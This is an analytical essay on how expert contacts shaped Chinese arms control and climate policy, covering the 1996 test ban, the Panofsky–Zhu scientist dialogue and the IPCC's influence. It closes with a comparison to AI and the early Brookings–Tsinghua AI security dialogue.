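In 1963 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, asked for a report on the new treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere but not underground. The physicist Zhu Guangya, who organised China's atomic bomb project, titled his report "The Ban on Nuclear Tests Is a Big Scam". According to *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang 2019), Zhu argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had already done nearly all the tests they needed and wanted to stop China before it succeeded. In 1991 Zhu told American scientists in California that people exaggerated the military importance of nuclear weapons. In 1996 China signed a ban on all nuclear tests, although its weapons scientists wanted to do more.

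By then Chinese diplomats had spent sixteen years in the disarmament talks in Geneva, and Chinese weapons scientists had been meeting Americans unofficially for eight. Scholars disagree about how much either kind of contact contributed to China's change of position.

### What Johnston found

Johnston's *Social States* covers 1980 to 2000, when China went from distrusting arms control institutions to taking part in them about as actively as the other nuclear powers. He chose China as a hard case because its leaders had a long tradition of power politics, it might one day rival the United States, and it had only recently begun to join such institutions. He wanted to know why such a country would accept limits on its weapons that did not increase its relative power. He conducted more than 120 interviews, some with Japanese and Singaporean practitioners, and looked for rewards or sanctions that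 might explain each decision.

He found that Chinese delegates mimicked other delegations at the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiate arms treaties. They learned to write working papers and to argue technical points instead of making political speeches. Keeping up with the negotiations took expertise, so the foreign ministry built up a group of specialists. Their knowledge eventually allowed them to coordinate policy across the government, despite rivalry from the army and the nuclear weapons industry. As a result, China had officials with a professional stake in continuing to take part in the negotiations.

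Johnston attributed China's decisions in 1996 to accept the nuclear test ban and a revised protocol on landmines, which required designs less harmful to civilians, to social influence. Both decisions went against the army's interests, since it wanted to complete its nuclear programme and made money selling mines. Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would spare the country condemnation and preserve its image as a responsible great power. Criticism from non-Western governments after China's nuclear tests of 1993 to 1996 especially concerned them.

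Criticism did not always work. China refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and resisted foreign appeals over human rights. Johnston discussed both cases. David Ambrosetti, a French political scientist who reviewed Johnston's book, thought the Ottawa campaign was weak because it bypassed the usual negotiations between governments and relied on loud moral demands from activists. Chinese officials seem to have minded disapproval mainly when it came from governments whose good opinion they wanted, in a forum they accepted.

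Johnston's example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a loose gathering where Asian and Pacific governments discuss security. He concluded that Chinese officials who took part came to believe that countries in the region could make themselves safer by cooperating. Ambrosetti found this the least convincing of the cases, partly because it relied on official speeches and media coverage. He also thought Johnston had trouble ruling out the possibility that Chinese leaders welcomed the forum as a counterweight to American pressure.

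The forum affected what China published. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, report that the forum encouraged members in August 1995 to issue statements of their defence policy, and that China published its first white paper on arms control about three months later. A Chinese foreign ministry official told them that the forum directly prompted a second white paper in 1998. The army led the drafting and timed the paper for that year's meeting in Manila. But most of the information in both papers was already public. China had adopted its neighbours' practice without revealing much, which looks more like mimicking than persuasion.

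### The test ban decision

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty is Johnston's strongest evidence because China accepted a military disadvantage and got no matching material gain. China had never before agreed in a multilateral treaty to verifiable limits on its own weapons capabilities. The United States had tested far more often and had a well-funded programme to keep its warheads reliable without explosions, so a ban would keep China well behind. Chinese weapons scientists also worried that American missile defences would later widen the gap, and said the country was "not technically ready" to sign.

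The foreign ministry argued that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake. It also expected the treaty to create calmer conditions for economic growth and encourage American and Russian disarmament. Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador to the Geneva talks, was especially active in making this case to military leaders. China's top leaders accepted the ministry's case, although the military advised them to continue testing.

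By January 1996, when France finished its last series of tests, China was the only country still testing nuclear weapons. Chinese governments had called for disarmament for decades, and most of the developing world supported the test ban treaty. When China announced on 29 July 1996 that it would stop testing, it described the decision partly as a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons, which had little to offer in return except their good opinion.

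However, China gave up less by accepting a test ban than it first appears. It carried out six tests in the 25 months to July 1996, more than twice its average rate. Zhu and his colleagues had persuaded the government to speed up when they saw a ban coming, and the moratorium came only hours after the last explosion. During the negotiations, Chinese diplomats demanded an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as blasting for construction, which helped give China more time to test. In 1999 the government disclosed that it had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, so its leaders may have been fairly confident in their arsenal by the time they signed.

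China also faced some material pressure. Japan suspended grant aid after a Chinese test in May 1995, and some analysts thought that Beijing cancelled another test that autumn to avoid further cuts. Yet China tested twice in 1996 while the grants were still frozen, and Japan never extended the freeze to its much larger loans. Gill and Medeiros treat the Japanese measures as one pressure among several, and the measures seem unlikely to have mattered more to Beijing than its nuclear programme.

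By contrast, when the United States pressed China over weapons sales to Iran, Chinese officials changed what they did because of bargains, which they interpreted as narrowly as they could. Washington offered to activate a dormant agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation if China stopped helping Iran's nuclear programme, and in October 1997 China promised in writing to provide no new help. Chinese officials then described a cancelled reactor sale as "suspended". After an earlier promise to stop exporting one type of cruise missile, China had continued helping Iran build its own version.

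### Reputation, entrapment or interest

Even if contact with other governments led China to accept the test ban, Chinese leaders may not have changed their beliefs. *Coercive Engagement* argues that the United States used "rhetorical entrapment" and that socialization played no part. In this account, American diplomats appealed to commitments that Chinese leaders had made in public, so the leaders could not reject the ban without contradicting themselves. Johnston argues that officials accepted it because they wanted other governments to think well of them. Both explanations fit the public record, and neither requires leaders to believe that testing is wrong. Gill and Medeiros found that officials justified the decision by appealing to China's national interest and showed no sign of a more cooperative view of security.

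Ambrosetti objected mainly to Johnston's distinction between caring about reputation and seeking material power. Officials with a good reputation abroad can often obtain more staff, money and influence at home. The foreign ministry's arms control department, founded in 1997, grew while the rest of the ministry was shrinking, which gives this objection some support. Ambrosetti also suspected that powerful states help to organise the disapproval that Johnston treated as social pressure.

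Tudoroiu (2024), in *China as Socializee*, accepts that Chinese experts, senior officials and political leaders were socialized, but only in the shallower of Checkel's two senses. They learned to play the role expected of them without necessarily believing it was right. China then usually tried to change the institutions' norms to suit its own interests.

Johnston addresses some criticisms in advance in his book. He acknowledges that governments sometimes offered China rewards and that secrecy makes research on Chinese security policy difficult. Olson criticised the book for neglecting the other participants, but this was deliberate, because Johnston wanted to study how a newcomer responds. He maintained that contact in these institutions had led Chinese officials to accept more cooperative and self-constraining commitments. That claim about conduct is easier to defend than the claim that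 the regional forum persuaded them.

### Panofsky's dialogue with Chinese weapons scientists

The main unofficial channel started with Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who was advising China on a particle accelerator. He also chaired the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which was already meeting Soviet scientists. On 23 May 1988, he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts in Beijing, including the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb. The only other American present was an undergraduate who took notes. Panofsky presented the ABM Treaty as an example of what such talks could achieve.

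The Chinese had practical reasons to listen. In 1986 Deng Xiaoping had given in to international pressure and ended atmospheric tests, overruling the people in charge of the weapons programme. Zhu and his colleagues realised that diplomacy could suddenly change their work, and they wanted to know what might come next.

They also kept the meetings under close control. Zhu needed clearance from the Central Military Commission, the top military authority, to open the dialogue. He did not attend the sessions of the second meeting, in October 1988, but his team reported to him every night, and he suggested what to ask and which opinions to express. Johnston expected persuasion to work best on people with some freedom from their superiors, which these participants lacked. But Zhu, their superior, was a physicist with direct access to the leadership, so he could pass on anything that convinced him.

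Chinese participants' private statements to the Americans did not reliably reflect policy. Several said that Beijing had significantly softened its conditions for joining arms control talks. In the early 1980s, China had said it would consider joining once the superpowers cut their arsenals by half. But by 1988 it officially required "drastic" or "substantial" cuts without giving a figure, which made it easier to refuse.

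Panofsky and Richard Garwin, another American physicist in the group, later credited the dialogue with helping to bring about China's accession to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and its signature of the test ban. Panofsky gave the example of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the Americans had argued were not worth their cost. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had defended them, changed his mind, but said the risk of radioactive pollution, not Panofsky, had convinced him. In 1996, eight years after the first meeting, Chinese negotiators in Geneva were still asking for the test ban to allow peaceful explosions. If the American argument had reached China's leadership before then, the wish for more tests had outweighed it.

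Zhu's change of view is also hard to assess. In a speech in California in October 1991, he endorsed the idea, from a report by the American committee, that nuclear weapons should serve only to deter other countries from using theirs. This was close to China's long-standing pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, so he risked little by saying it. In a paper he co-wrote in 1992, he observed that new weapons usually set off a new round of the arms race. That same year, the United States proposed a comprehensive test ban, and he helped persuade his government to test faster. He may have sincerely wanted all countries to show restraint without wanting China to go first.

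The American scientists had moved towards the Chinese position on the first use of nuclear weapons, or had reached it independently. Panofsky told the Chinese in 1988 that he hoped the United States would also promise not to use them first. President Obama still had not made that promise when he left office 28 years later. The American scientists had as much trouble as their Chinese colleagues getting their own government to adopt a view the two groups shared.

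### A new profession

The meetings had a clearer effect on who worked on arms control in China. In September 1990, probably to prepare for the trip to California, Zhu held a meeting to get more people to study it. He helped make arms control physics a branch of applied physics and began training students. In 1991 the Chinese side set up the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, made up entirely of government employees, as a counterpart to Panofsky's committee.

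Zhu's assistant Zou Yunhua, a military officer, attended both meetings in 1988 and later worked with Panofsky at Stanford. In January 1994, as the test ban negotiations opened, she wrote in a Chinese foreign policy journal that a ban was "an inevitable development". She then served with the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Her article is better evidence of influence than most of what the scientists told foreigners, because she was writing for Chinese readers and most of the military establishment leaned against a ban. But she was predicting a ban, which she could have done without welcoming it.

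The two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also began working together. According to Garwin, the Academy dialogue had arranged the first meeting between their experts. In the late 1990s, American laboratories provided sensors, computers and software for a joint demonstration of how to guard and track nuclear material. The exchanges ended in 1999, after a congressional committee, in the Cox Report, accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

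Some cooperation resumed under Obama, and in 2017 a joint project removed enriched nuclear fuel from Ghana. Before going further, Beijing wanted a letter from Washington apologising for the Cox Report and acknowledging that the earlier exchanges had been legal. Congress would not agree to the letter, so the way the earlier programme ended was still an obstacle to starting a new one eighteen years later.

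The Academy dialogue lasted longer, and by 2006 its members had concluded that they did not always mean the same thing by the same words. They spent about two years on the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, which appeared in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. Most needed only a translation. Some had one meaning in one language and several equivalents in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition. They printed competing interpretations of terms that soldiers and diplomats used differently even within one language. Johnston was on the American team. Qian Shaojun, a general whom Gill and Medeiros had described as the Chinese military's leading voice on arms control, supervised the Chinese review.

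According to the National Academies, this work led to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain delivered in 2015. This is the clearest case of unofficial work becoming official, although it took seven years and committed no one to a policy. Shared definitions help people understand a disagreement but may not resolve it. American and Chinese AI experts later started their own glossary.

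### Old disagreements and a growing arsenal

A separate series of unofficial nuclear talks ran for 15 years with about $5 million from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon. Some participants were close to policymaking. A participant list from CSIS (2006), a Washington think tank, includes the senior colonel who directed arms control at China's defence ministry. The agency stopped funding the talks in 2019. CGSR, a research centre at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, attributes this to falling Chinese participation and American frustration that Beijing would not agree to official talks.

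China's basic positions barely changed between 1988 and 2017. In 1988 the Chinese participants explained China's no-first-use pledge and said that the superpowers must make deep cuts before China joined any agreement. Pacific Forum (2018) records that at the 2017 meeting the Chinese side stressed the same pledge and a "lean and effective" force, and said that China's approach to nuclear policy had not changed since 1964.

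The two sides also disagreed about whether openness makes war less likely. Western officials generally think that countries feel safer when they know what weapons their rivals have. The Chinese army has long seen secrecy as a form of deterrence, and feared that disclosure would expose its weaknesses. Secrecy makes some sense for a country with few missiles, because an enemy who does not know their number or location cannot be sure of destroying them all. Decades of conversation had taught specialists on each side what the other thought, but by Haas's definition they were still not one epistemic community on this point, because they held opposite beliefs about cause and effect.

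Each side blamed the other for the lack of progress. CISSM's *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under Obama, as saying China did not appear "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its weapons. A Chinese perspective published by the Arms Control Association (2026) says the United States never took Chinese concerns seriously.

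China's arsenal grew in the meantime. Santoro (2022), in *US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, cited new evidence of a significant build-up and noted that the two governments had never held an official dialogue devoted to strategic nuclear weapons. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* describes larger and more survivable Chinese forces and a more aggressive posture. It also concludes that China has abandoned its no-first-use policy, which Chinese participants in the unofficial talks had continued to affirm.

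The build-up is evidence against the idea that two decades of meetings had given Chinese leaders a general preference for restraint. It does not break the test ban, which limits explosions, not the number of warheads. It is also consistent with Johnston's earlier article, *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, in which he argued that China could already enlarge its force two- or threefold. Whether it did so would depend on its military doctrine, resources and treaty commitments, and on US decisions.

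Official arms control consultations finally opened in November 2023. Beijing suspended them in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

### How far the experts' views travelled

Unofficial talks may have contributed to that suspension. At a meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the chance to avoid an arms race had gone and blamed the United States. Others were less pessimistic, but not encouraging. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, reports that someone summarised their opinions for senior officials, and considers it highly likely that these opinions influenced the decision to suspend. That influence is the group's own inference, and the Taiwan dispute alone might have led to the suspension. If the group is right, China's leaders were listening to their arms control specialists, who by then said little in favour of talking to Washington.

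In 1996 the specialists brought the leadership a more cooperative message. They succeeded when a ministry with its own reasons for wanting the treaty could present it as good for China, and when most of the world was also asking for it. China faced no comparable pressure to limit its warheads in 2024. Leaders in both periods had specialists who understood the foreign arguments well, but they used that expertise for different ends.

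The test ban decision has lasted better than the official talks. Rebecca Johnson (2013) found in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice* that no country that signed the treaty had tested since. But neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and Kimball notes in *Revitalizing Diplomatic Efforts to Advance CTBT Entry into Force* that it cannot enter into force until they and several others do. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) notes that in October 2025 President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear weapons testing. If the United States did carry out explosive tests, Chinese weapons scientists could revive the argument for testing that they lost in 1996, and China's foreign ministry would find it harder to rebut.

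The specialists have stayed involved for years. Hu Side, a weapons designer who attended both meetings in 1988, worked on the glossary and was still on the Chinese list for a dialogue in Beijing in January 2013, according to Pacific Forum (2013). Younger people have joined them. The Chinese side brought a group of young scientists and analysts, along with its 17 participants, to the gloomy Shanghai meeting. Two months after the suspension, Liu (2024), in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, published his impressions of the unofficial dialogue in a Chinese magazine. He argued that if Moscow and Washington could build a framework during the Cold War, China and the United States still could. The American Academy helped hold another unofficial dialogue in July 2025.

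## Climate science and diplomacy between China and the United States since 1988

In 1988, the year Panofsky first met China's weapons scientists, two other contacts between Chinese and foreign experts began. Two United Nations agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which scientists recommended by governments review published research on global warming. In California, the energy analyst Mark Levine set up a group at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to work with Chinese institutes on saving energy.

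In 1988, Chinese leaders saw climate change as a matter for scientists and diplomats. Iselin Stensdal, who traced the policy from that year, found that they came to treat it as an economic development issue within a decade and as a national priority by 2007. During that period, Chinese scientists told ministers that a warmer climate would damage China itself. Scholars disagree about whether the government acted because it believed the scientists or because cleaner energy suited it for other reasons.

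### How the warning reached ministers

China joined the IPCC largely to defend its interests. Gao (2019), the weather agency official who organised much of China's work with the IPCC, says in *China's participation in and contribution to IPCC* that the main motive was to protect the rights and interests of developing countries. Lai (2021), in *The evolution of China's climate change policy*, describes the guidelines for environmental negotiations that the foreign ministry, the planning commission and two other agencies agreed in 1990. According to the guidelines, rich countries had caused the damage and should pay for the remedy, and protecting the environment should not hold back growth.

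Few Chinese scientists took part in IPCC assessments at first. Yu (2019), in *IPCC Author Team Selection, Author Duty and Organization*, counts nine Chinese authors in the first assessment (1990), 22 in the third (2001) and 72 in the fifth (2013–14), still only about 5% of all authors across the fifth's three main volumes. But each IPCC working group has two co-chairs, one of whom must come from a developing country or an economy in transition. A Chinese scientist has held that post in the physical science group in every cycle since the third.

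Ding Yihui, the first of these co-chairs, had become director of China's new National Climate Center in 1994 and built a network of 700 scientists. According to *Shaping China’s Climate Change Epistemic Community*, he argued strongly that human activity now affected the climate more than natural causes did, a view that gained acceptance in China only gradually. His successor as co-chair, Qin Dahe, also headed the weather agency. Both men assessed the science abroad and ran government bodies at home, the kind of posts that Haas thought experts needed.

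The weather agency coordinated climate policy until 1998, when the planning ministry, whose officials were responsible for coal and growth, took over. Conrad (2010) argues in *Bureaucratic land rush* that such transfers matter a great deal because Chinese climate policy results from bargaining between agencies and depends on which of them has the most power. The scientists needed another way to influence policy, and in June 2005 Qin and other academicians, including the veteran meteorologist Ye Duzheng, wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee to propose a national committee of climate experts. The government set one up in early 2007.

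By then China was writing its own assessments, modelled on the IPCC's. The science ministry launched the first in December 2002 with 88 experts and published it in February 2007. The second followed in November 2011 and the third in 2015. More than 500 experts and 15 government departments worked on the third, according to *Comprehensive analysis on China's National Climate Change Assessment Reports* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2019). The departments included the foreign ministry and the planning ministry, so officials who would later have to negotiate or set targets helped organise the review of the science.

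The national assessments showed ministers how warming would affect Chinese farms and rivers. For a party that remembers famine, the threat to food was more pressing than the planet's average temperature. *Dire Warnings From First Chinese Climate Change Report* (Harmsen, 2006) reported that the science ministry's first findings, released in December 2006, blamed human emissions for increasingly serious problems. *Food security at risk* (China Daily, 2007) reported that output of rice, wheat and corn could fall by up to 37% in the second half of the century if governments did not curb emissions in time.

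The 37% was a worst case, and other estimates varied widely. The IPCC's *Food and Fiber Production*, from a regional report of the late 1990s, had projected changes in Chinese yields by 2050 of −78% to +15% for rice and −21% to +55% for wheat. eFeedLink's *China's government sees climate change threat to grain crop* (2012) reported that China's second assessment put the possible fall in grain output by 2050 at 5% to 20%. Chinese officials were responding mainly to projected losses, since the losses scientists had already measured were small. The third assessment estimated that climate change had lowered wheat yields by 1.27% and maize yields by 1.73% between 1980 and 2008.

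The science can be traced into policy documents. *China's National Climate Change Program*, which the government published in June 2007, repeats the IPCC's finding that human emissions had likely caused most of the warming of the past 50 years. It also puts China's own warming over a century at 0.5 to 0.8 degrees, the same range as the national assessment. The drafters took the word "likely" from the IPCC's 2001 report, although the panel had strengthened it to "very likely" four months before the programme came out. The finding clearly came from the IPCC, but its inclusion doesn't show whether the planning ministry cared about it.

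The changes inside the government are more telling. In 2007 the premier, Wen Jiabao, took charge of a climate group of more than 20 ministers. According to Gao, every member receives an explanation of each new IPCC report as soon as it appears. A government that wanted only to sound responsible abroad would have had less reason to do this. But foreign attention was also rising, and C2ES's *China's Strategic Priorities in International Climate Change Negotiations* links the reorganisation in Beijing to it. In April 2007 the International Energy Agency had said that China could become the world's largest emitter that year.

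### American laboratories and foundations

Levine's group taught Chinese officials how to save energy, which most of them already wanted to do. China had issued its first efficiency standards for household appliances in 1989. In 1995 the standards bureau asked the Berkeley researchers to help revise the refrigerator standard, and its staff came to California to learn how to calculate the costs and savings. In an interview with Allan Chen for the laboratory, Levine said his group offered training only after the government promised to issue standards once it knew how. China issued the revised refrigerator standard eighteen months after the training began, and eventually had standards for 22 household products.

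The exchanges then grew. Berkeley Lab counts more than 96 person-months of training for Chinese officials in one three-year period. In 1993 American government money helped start an energy efficiency centre in Beijing. The Packard Foundation and the Energy Foundation paid for a programme that connected Chinese officials with researchers around the world. According to Berkeley Lab's *Mark Levine*, the programme later became an independent foundation that spends more than $50 million a year. The Americans also persuaded China's certification centre to adopt the criteria of Energy Star, the American efficiency label, making it easier to sell appliances in both markets.

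None of this required Chinese officials to worry about the climate. Levine said their foremost concern was having enough energy for economic development. In the terms used earlier, this was mostly adaptation. It still reduced carbon emissions considerably, and the laboratory expected the appliance standards to cut them by more than 100 million tonnes by 2020.

Some of these contacts later reached advisers who did work on climate policy. According to Berkeley Lab, He Jiankun, an engineer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, led the Chinese side of a joint research centre with Berkeley. But he had been deputy director of the national expert committee since 2007, so the Americans were working with someone who already had influence.

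### Expert ideas and domestic interests

The order of events helps to separate the explanations.

| Date | Science and expert contact | Chinese policy | Energy, industry and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990 | IPCC begins, with nine Chinese authors | Guidelines put development first | China emits half as much carbon dioxide as the United States |
| 2002–2005 | First national assessment begins; scientists write to the Central Committee | No emissions or energy-intensity target | Fossil fuel emissions grow 15.6% a year |
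| 2006–2007 | First assessment comes out; expert committee starts work | Target to cut energy use per unit of output by 20% (2006); climate programme (2007) | China becomes the largest emitter |
| 2009 | Experts brief negotiators before the Copenhagen summit | Pledge to cut carbon per unit of output by 40–45% from 2005 to 2020 | Stimulus keeps growth high |
| 2013–2015 | Third national assessment | Promise to peak emissions by 2030 | Severe smog; large investment in wind and solar power |
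| 2019–2020 | Tsinghua study of low-carbon paths | Pledge of carbon neutrality before 2060 | Pandemic; new coal plants |

Energy security is the most likely reason for China's first step, the 20% target. The government announced it in March 2006, nine months before the public heard the findings of the national assessment. Energy use had been growing faster than the economy, prices were rising, and President Hu Jintao wanted development to mean more than growth. Scientists had been working inside the ministries since 2002, so their warnings may have helped, but officials had enough reasons to act without them. A 2007 study by Heggelund, as Lai summarises it, ranked the need for energy first among the causes of Chinese policy. Vulnerability to climate change came second, ahead of foreign money for clean projects and international pressure, and concern for the global climate came last.

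Urban air pollution later gave China another reason to limit coal. In January 2013 the worst smog on record covered Beijing, and that September the government adopted a plan to cut air pollution that limited the use of coal. China's coal consumption fell from 2014 to 2016. Because the fall came so soon after the smog, it is harder to credit to the IPCC. But the smog cannot explain the targets of 2006 and 2009, and a government that cared only about smog could have relied on power-station filters that remove soot and sulphur but not carbon dioxide.

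Chinese companies and provinces with large stakes in solar power also wanted ambitious climate targets. China set a national price for solar power in 2011 and planned to invest about $149 billion in solar between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 it accounted for nearly a third of the world's investment in renewable energy. Most of this happened after China made its first climate commitments, so the solar industry better explains why the policy lasted than why it began. But the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had provided an earlier source of money by letting rich countries pay for projects that cut emissions in poorer ones. Beijing had approved 255 of these projects by the end of 2006.

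Lai argues that two domestic conditions best explain Chinese policy: whether the top leader has secured his power and how worried he is about growth. Expert advice increased fairly steadily while policy went back and forth, so advice alone cannot explain the reversals. This is a strong objection to the claim that experts simply persuaded officials, but a weaker one to the claim that scientists changed the general direction of policy and politics decided the pace.

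Lai's own explanation also has trouble with some periods. Lai rates concern about growth as very high in both 1990–2005 and 2015–19, yet China was at its most resistant in the first period and its most cooperative in the second. Lai attributes the cooperation to Xi Jinping's secure position. But Xi was even more secure in 2020 and 2021, when Lai thinks policy went backwards, and Lai attributes that reversal to concern about growth. With two conditions available to explain six periods, one or the other will usually fit each period.

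Other researchers give the experts more credit. Stensdal thinks a coalition of people inside and outside government used its accumulated knowledge to change policy, and that economic conditions also played a part. *China's Participation in Global Governance on Climate Mitigation* argues that epistemic communities, especially their Chinese members, helped move China from symbolic participation to real cooperation. FNI's *The Power of Advice* (2010) found that semi-official institutes and certain universities could have a very high impact because of their administrative links, their personal ties and the quality of their knowledge. *Experts and the science-policy interface in China's climate policy* (2022) makes the more guarded claim that experts give China's negotiators "ammunition" and that policymakers weigh expert advice against political considerations before deciding.

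China's carbon neutrality pledge shows how hard it is to tell whether expert advice shaped a decision or justified one already made. From 2019, a large group at Tsinghua, including He Jiankun, worked out what a low-carbon economy would require and cost. In September 2020, Xi told the United Nations that China would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. The group's calculations supported the pledge, but Xi may have wanted to make one before he saw them. Meanwhile, companies and provinces were planning or building about 200 new coal plants. In the first quarter of 2021, China's emissions were 5% above their pre-pandemic level.

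The scientists probably convinced officials that warming threatened China. That belief made it easier to choose policies that also promised secure energy, clean air and exports, but it was seldom strong enough to make the government give up growth.

### Xie Zhenhua and his American counterparts

Xie Zhenhua became head of China's climate delegation in 2007. He had graduated in engineering physics from Tsinghua, worked on environmental protection since 1982 and run the national environment agency for twelve years. Todd Stern was his American counterpart from 2009 to 2016. John Kerry dealt with Xie as secretary of state and again as President Biden's climate envoy from 2021. Xie had stepped down in 2019 to advise the Tsinghua group, but the Chinese government brought him back in February 2021, a month after Kerry became envoy.

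Stern and Kerry have both called Xie a friend and said that their trust in each other helped them reach agreements. The Transition Institute (2022) reports that some observers also credit Xie for the relatively good tone of climate diplomacy, which one source called an "oasis in the middle of the desert" of China's foreign relations. Negotiators tend to think well of their own friendships, however, and the record is mixed. By December 2012, Xie had known Stern for more than three years, yet he told a summit in Doha that developing countries were "victims of climate change" and that rich ones must do more. The following year, China joined 132 developing countries in walking out of the talks in Warsaw.

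In November 2014, a year after Warsaw, Xi and President Obama jointly announced new climate targets. Xie and Stern were no closer as friends than they had been a few months before, but their leaders now wanted a deal. Knowing each other well seems to have helped the two negotiators find out quickly what the other side would accept and make offers without worrying about leaks or misunderstandings. There is little sign that they changed each other's minds about who should pay for climate change.

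### The suspension of 2022

On 5 August 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The suspension was one of eight measures, which also included cancelling several military talks. Chinese officials chose to show their anger by stopping the climate talks because Washington valued them. Nothing had happened to make the officials doubt the science.

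The interruption had little effect on domestic policy. Eleven days after the talks were suspended, Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. China kept its targets for 2030 and 2060, and scientists from both countries went on working in the IPCC. Kerry and Xie stayed in touch informally. Formal talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November, and a year later the two governments started a working group that they had promised in Glasgow in 2021. The interruption halted official contact for about three months and probably delayed progress by longer than that.

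### American reversals

The United States had national climate assessments before China did. A 1990 law requires one every four years, although the first three came out in 2000, 2009 and 2014. The American assessments examined how warming affects the country's economy and each of its regions, much as the Chinese assessments did for China. American and Chinese specialists largely agreed about the causes of warming, but their agreement never gave the United States a secure climate policy.

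President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, the global climate accord of 2015. In November 2018 federal agencies published the main volume of the fourth National Climate Assessment, which warned of heavy economic losses. Trump told reporters that he did not believe it. The withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, Biden rejoined three months later, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office in January 2025. That July he signed a law that cut back many of the clean energy subsidies in Biden's Inflation Reduction Act, less than three years after it was enacted.

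Specialists lost access as well as influence. In February 2025 the Trump administration stopped American officials from attending an IPCC session in Hangzhou, the panel's first full session in China. China Daily presented the meeting as a sign of China's commitment and noted that more than 100 Chinese experts had contributed to IPCC reports. In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave the panel. Many of the American scientists had spent decades on this work and still understood the problem as well as before.

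Distrust of China contributed to these reversals. Levine described a vicious circle in which neither country would act boldly until the other did. Many Americans thought limits on US emissions would give Chinese exporters an advantage, and in 2017 Trump complained that the Paris Agreement let China build coal plants. Years of talks had produced more agreement about climate science than about what each country could expect from the other.

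China's policy has been steadier. Xi kept three energy and carbon targets that he inherited from Hu. In September 2025, while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement, he promised for the first time to cut China's total emissions, by 7% to 10% from their peak by 2035. He cannot have made that promise to win American approval. However, China's policy has never faced a change of ruling party, which American policy failed to survive. The promise also suits China because it sells much of the world's clean energy equipment. In Carbon Brief's *Dr Sun Yixian on his new database tracking Chinese climate ‘leadership’*, a July 2026 interview, Sun expects the American retreat to help Chinese climate projects win foreign partners, but is not sure that China will start new ones.

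### Differences from AI

Climate scientists can measure the physical process they study. Chinese weather stations recorded a century of warming, and foreign scientists could check the result against their own data. Nobody has comparable records of AI systems escaping human control. AI researchers have to use experiments and incidents to judge how later systems will behave, and private companies hold much of the evidence.

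The IPCC also had time to build trust. Nineteen years passed between its founding and China's first climate programme, and governments approved the summary of each report line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI, the International AI Safety Report, first appeared in full only in January 2025. AI systems change so quickly that an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe models that companies had already replaced.

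Military rivalry was also weaker. In 2001, according to *Sino-American Climate Diplomacy* (2022), China's economy was 13% the size of America's, and American elites were content with it as a junior partner. Competition has grown since then, but closing a coal plant does not expose a country to attack, whereas a government may fear that delaying a powerful AI system would. Even so, a dispute over Taiwan halted the climate talks, and talks on AI are likely to be at least as vulnerable to such disputes.

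In climate policy, officials could often follow scientists' advice in ways that also made money. AI companies in both countries earn more by moving faster, and no industry as large as solar power profits from restraint. An official persuaded that AI is dangerous would therefore find it harder to act than Xie's colleagues did.

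## From expert meetings on AI to the first official talks, 2019–2024

In July 2019, Tsinghua University in Beijing held a session on AI risks at its World Peace Forum. Afterwards, people from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. They asked whether the two institutions could start a dialogue on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October.

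The governments followed years later, when American and Chinese officials held a single session on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts had already agreed on this, so it is the best case from these years for studying whether leaders took an idea from experts.

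### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, includes several participants' accounts of how the dialogue worked. When Chris Meserole helped start the dialogue at Brookings, an AI program had recently beaten the best human players of the board game Go, and people in both capitals were talking about a race. He worried about an arms race in which each government would build up its military AI because the other was doing so, and a misunderstanding could then lead to a war neither wanted. He also believed that rules on nuclear weapons had started between the United States and the Soviet Union and spread to other countries, and he hoped rules on AI would develop the same way.

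The participants were close to government but not in it. Colin Kahl, who later led the American team, had been Biden's under secretary of defence for policy. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, and R. David Edelman, a technology specialist, had also worked in government. On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, said she and her colleagues drew on some 20 to 30 experts, who also met among themselves between rounds.

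By Cross's measures this was a fairly cohesive group. The two teams held eleven rounds by January 2025, and *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at fourteen by June 2026. Many of the same people came back each time. The teams met in third countries, published nothing for the first few years and left time for dinners and private conversations. Meserole thought the friendships from the first meetings helped the dialogue survive the pandemic, when it moved online.

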